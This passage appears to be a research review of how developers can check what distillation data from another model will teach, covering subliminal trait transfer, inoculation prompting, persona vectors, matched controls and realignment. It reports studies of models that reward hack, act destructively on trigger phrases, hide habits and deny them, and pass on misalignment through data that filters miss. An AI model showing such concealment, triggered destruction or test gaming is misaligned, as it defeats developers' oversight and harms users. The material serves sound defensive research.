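Inspection can miss rare problems unless it is thorough. *Countdown-Code* (2026) generated training data with OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 trajectories that passed an automated test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were reward hacks. Someone who read 100 of the trajectories at random would have about a 30% chance of seeing no reward hacks.

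Even reading every trajectory may not be enough. Of ten randomly chosen honest solutions in Azarbal and colleagues' data, seven had reasoning that looked innocent. A grader could have flagged the more suspicious passages only if someone had asked it to judge the reasoning as well as the code.

Editing the data can also fail to remove a trait. In an experiment with command-line tasks, Dang and colleagues used a teacher that tended to give every user full access to files. They replaced each command that did so with a more restrictive one before training the student. The effect was small, but the student still chose full access in 7.7% of the cases they measured, compared with none for the original model.

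## How can developers check what another policy's data will teach?

No single check covers everything a student might pick up from another policy's data. Comparing the trained student with a matched control gives the most direct evidence, but only about the situations tested. Most ways of blocking a trait during training require the developer to name the trait first. Researchers have tried nearly all of these methods on traits they planted themselves, such as a love of owls.

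### Keep records of each trajectory

Several later checks need information that is easy to save when a policy generates a trajectory and hard to reconstruct afterward.

| What to record | What a developer can do with it later |
|---|---|
| The policy's exact version and base model | Test the same policy, and find out whether it shares starting weights with the student |
| The full prompt, including system prompts and hints | Look for instructions that encouraged bad behavior, and test the student under the same prompt |
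| Each token's probability, under the sampling settings actually used | Compute importance weights and the ESS |
| Every filter, and the trajectories it rejected | Estimate how often the policy misbehaved, and see which tasks are missing from the data |

The trajectories that a filter rejects can be the most informative part of the data. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the filter discarded far more of the deletion teacher's plans than of the controls'. That difference was a clear warning about the teacher, even though the plans that passed the filter looked harmless. Dang and colleagues recommend treating the origin of distillation data as part of the safety case for any deployed agent.

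Public disclosure rules require much less. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". The Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the source categories that providers must cover, but the required detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. If training continues after release, providers must update the summary every six months, or sooner for a material change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

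An outsider can learn from such a summary that a model was trained on synthetic data. But the summary gives data sizes only in broad ranges and describes the data in general terms, so the outsider can't use it to reconstruct the prompts, sampling probabilities or rejected trajectories.

### Test the teacher on ambiguous tasks

Dang and colleagues also recommend testing both teacher and student on tasks where several actions are plausible and the instructions don't specify which to take. Their 100 ambiguous tasks cover ten areas, including user accounts, cloud infrastructure and legal compliance. In another 20 tasks the prompt forbids destructive actions, and in a further 20 a destructive action is correct.

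A test like this can expose a biased teacher, but the size of the teacher's bias poorly predicts how much of it the student will acquire. In one experiment, teachers learned to use "chmod", a command that changes file permissions, before considering alternatives. The table shows how often each model used it first.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
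|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 95% | 0% | 45% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 80% | 10% | 15% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 20 tasks, but two teachers with rates of 85% and 95% still had students that ended at 5% and 45%.

Teacher tests can also miss conditional behavior. In Dang and colleagues' study, the trigger-phrase teacher acted destructively in 18% to 64% of tasks across three runs when the phrase was present, and in 6% to 12% when it was absent. A developer who didn't know the phrase would have seen only the lower rates.

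### Choose a teacher with a different base model

Subliminal learning is usually strongest between models with the same starting weights, so an unrelated teacher should be safer. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote 40,000 number sequences under a biased prompt, and each student trained on the 10,000 sequences it scored as most suggestive of the trait. The Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time when a misaligned Qwen teacher wrote the numbers, but at most 0.42% of the time when Llama or Gemma wrote them.

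The protection is weaker for richer data. Training on data from Dang and colleagues' Llama teacher, which was biased toward deletion, raised three Qwen students' average rate of destructive first choices from 16.2% to 25.5%, although one student's rate fell to 3.6%. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on chat and maths answers from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen that they had instructed to love an animal. Before training, they removed answers that mentioned the animal or related words, and any that a language-model judge flagged. The Llama student still named that animal as its favorite 34% of the time.

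An unrelated teacher may also be less convenient, since matching the teacher's probabilities is simplest when both models share a vocabulary.

### Screen or rewrite the data

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. To find one, a developer takes a model's average activations when it displays the trait and subtracts its average activations when it doesn't. The developer can then screen a dataset by measuring how much further its responses lie along this direction than the student's own responses to the same prompts. A large difference predicts that training will push the student toward the trait.

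*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, so persona vectors can be fairly stable. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to extract some directions, though researchers can sometimes extract them from a related fine-tuned model. Neither result shows that screening data with these vectors keeps a student model from acquiring a hidden trait.

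There is better evidence for a related score that uses probabilities instead of activations. Liu and colleagues' preference gap measures how much more likely a response becomes under the biased prompt. In one experiment, they replaced 3,000 of a student's 10,000 training examples after each pass through the data. Choosing the replacements that scored highest under the current student produced a stronger trait than choosing at random in all six combinations of model and trait, by 0.4 to 94 percentage points. The score therefore identifies data that teach the trait, but its usefulness varies widely, and computing it requires a prompt that describes the trait.

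*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports nearly perfect detection of traits carried by a model's output vocabulary, in the setting it tested. The main remaining gap was in detecting conditional behavior carried by the rest of the network.

A developer can also alter the data without knowing what trait to look for. Prasanna and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, showing the student 16,000 training examples in total each time.

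| Change to the data | Student names the teacher's animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Rephrase the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Rephrase the answers in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Rephrase whole answers at once | 5% | 53% |
| Show 1,000 distinct examples 16 times each | 2% | About the same as with no change |

Rephrasing whole answers removed most of the preference, but also much of the reasoning that made the teacher useful. Repeating a smaller set of examples avoided this loss. It may have worked because the student memorized particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern common to all the answers. Using fewer distinct examples also seemed to weaken transfer when Prasanna and colleagues distilled models with secret habits, but they are unsure why, or whether it would work for misalignment.

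Replacing up to 20% of the teacher's data with the student's own answers reduced the preference and the maths gains together, so it was no better than using less of the teacher's data.

### Change the prompt during training

*Inoculation prompting* means training a model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing the instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalized Spanish. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to capitalize but still answered in English.

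Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. In the two-answer model, the push toward an answer with probability p is 1 − p. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 95%, the push toward Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

The same method nearly eliminated broad misalignment after training on three datasets, one of which contained insecure code. The training prompts told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. General abilities did not get significantly worse, but the models still wrote insecure code. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the capitalization the model was supposed to learn.

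Adding the instruction to text that has already been generated makes the data off-policy, even if the student wrote the text. MacDiarmid and colleagues avoided this in RL by using the same instruction for sampling and training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started training Claude this way. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the instruction to finished episodes and fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests.

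*Recontextualization*, from Azarbal and colleagues, uses the mismatch deliberately. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. Suppose the model solves a task honestly 90% of the time under the first prompt and 50% under the second. Exact importance weights would be 0.56 for honest answers and 5 for dishonest ones, which would cancel the pull toward the first prompt's behavior. Recontextualization omits the weights because that pull teaches the model to be honest even when the prompt permits cheating. When the same team changed the prompts in the opposite direction in an experiment with honest coding solutions, hacking increased.

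Inoculation has two main weaknesses.

**The developer has to describe the trait.** In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, inoculation left maths gains intact, but it worked well only when the instruction identified the particular animal, not when it told the student that it loved animals in general. The instruction also has to elicit the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that elicit more of the trait work better. But models may refuse instructions to be harmful, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts barely elicited the trait.

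**A trait suppressed by inoculation can return when the prompt changes.** Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, in a distinctive format. Asked for its name in that format, a model without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation, which meant training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", reduced this to 1% or less in seven of the ten copies. Putting the instruction back in the prompt raised it to nearly 100% in the nine copies where inoculation had worked. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some copies.

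Training a model on its own answers reduces misalignment somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. In a similar experiment, training on a model's own answers substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning behind another model's answers also lowered DeepSeek's rate of misaligned answers, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

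Later work offers ways to look for these triggers and weaken them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behavior back more strongly when they produce internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt, which could help developers choose test prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a training stage that teaches the model to answer with the inoculation prompt as it would without it. Replacing the inoculation prompt with a specially learned token didn't contain the behavior in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where every related cue the researchers tried increased misalignment.

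### Limit movement toward a named trait

Liu and colleagues' method tracks one trait throughout training. Before training, they build a fixed set of prompts and answers that distinguishes a model with the trait from one without it. During training, they measure how far the student's probabilities on this set have drifted toward or away from the trait. If the drift d leaves a chosen range, the training loss gains a penalty:

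loss = ordinary loss + λ × (distance of d from the range)²

Inside the range the penalty is zero, so the student can learn everything else normally.

| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change in accuracy on the training task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.1 |
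| Qwen 7B, misaligned answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 0.0 |
| Llama 8B, owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.3 |

A general penalty on any change in the student's outputs reduced Qwen's misalignment by the same amount, but with a much larger drop in accuracy on the training task, about 12 points.

The targeted penalty kept the measured drift toward misalignment at zero on average, but 6.4% of Qwen's answers were still misaligned, so a single direction doesn't capture the whole trait. The method also can't control a trait that nobody thought to measure. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes STIFLE, a method that finds and blocks a trait without knowing it in advance. The experiments used only a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. STIFLE also assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, so it could miss a backdoor.

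### Compare the student with a matched control

A change in the student after distillation may come from the teacher's trait or from the format of the data. To separate them, a developer can train a second copy of the student on a neutral teacher's answers to the same tasks in the same format. By this comparison, nearly all of the increase in destructive first choices in Dang and colleagues' multi-turn test came from the deletion trait.

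One pair of students isn't enough, because results vary widely between students. The deletion teacher's three students had plan-only rates with a standard deviation of 25.6 points, so the standard error of their average was about 15 points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take about 26 training runs. This is feasible for small models, since all of Dang and colleagues' experiments together take about 24 GPU-hours, but would be very expensive for a frontier model.

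Finding a neutral teacher is also difficult. The format-matched teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions, and that preference transferred too. On tasks where deletion was correct, its students chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. A control like this can make the other student look worse. On the ambiguous multi-turn tasks, however, the control's students behaved much like the student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks.

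A developer who uses someone else's model has no unbiased but otherwise identical version of it to use as the control teacher. The developer could use an earlier version of the teacher instead, but the comparison would miss any trait that both versions have.

### Put the hidden trait into words

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the prompt that gave a teacher its trait. Suppose the teacher is the original model with a hidden prompt s*. If the original model uses some other prompt s, its average loss on the teacher's answers is

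loss(s) = constant + KL(answers under s* ‖ answers under s)

The KL divergence is zero when s = s*, so no prompt predicts the teacher's answers better than the hidden one, at least with unlimited and unfiltered data. Their method, SALVE, searches for a good approximation:

1. It places 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and trains them to make the teacher's answers as likely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
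2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into ordinary sentences.
3. It builds a full prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number sequences, and 18 of them named the teacher's animal. Methods that searched for text directly never named it. SALVE even recovered animals from number sequences that barely changed the Llama students trained on them. It needs only the data and the original model, so a developer could run it before training.

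It also found sycophancy and misalignment in preference data that the researchers had selected to teach those traits. On randomly selected data, an automated auditor almost never identified either trait from the recovered prompts. The prompts can include invented details, and one about sycophancy included an unrelated complaint about carbohydrates. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the datasets were built to contain a hidden effect. A single prompt may also describe only the strongest effect.

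Developers can also question a student model trained on the data. Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, each trained to have a habit, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it. They distilled each version into the original Llama using ordinary chat questions. Under a system prompt that pressed for disclosure, the teachers described their habit in 22% of answers, while the students did so in 65% at the checkpoints where they disclosed most. The students seem to have learned the habit faster than the denial. Removing the training answers that displayed the habit did not significantly reduce the students' disclosure rate.

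This could expose a teacher that conceals its behavior during direct tests, but the results depend heavily on the pair of models. Students based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama described the habit in only 18% of answers. When a different training method had taught the teachers to hide their habits, even the 70-billion-parameter students described them in only 7% of answers.

### Realign the student

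If a student has already become misaligned, more training can reverse much of the change. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on good answers after the models had learned to give harmful answers to one kind of request. Most of the models then gave almost no misaligned answers to a broad set of prompts, even when the good answers covered a different task from the harmful ones.

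An aligned teacher also realigned students, whether it wrote the training text or only scored the student's own text. It could do this even with text containing the original harmful answers, because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for that text. Realignment was more complete than the original transfer of misalignment between models, possibly because these models had received extensive safety training before the experiment.

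Hidden triggers for misaligned behavior can survive further training on harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of standard questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was close to the original model's. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 0.41%, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

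The gap was much larger in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of models that had learned to reward hack. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but on some agentic tests as much as 70% of it remained.
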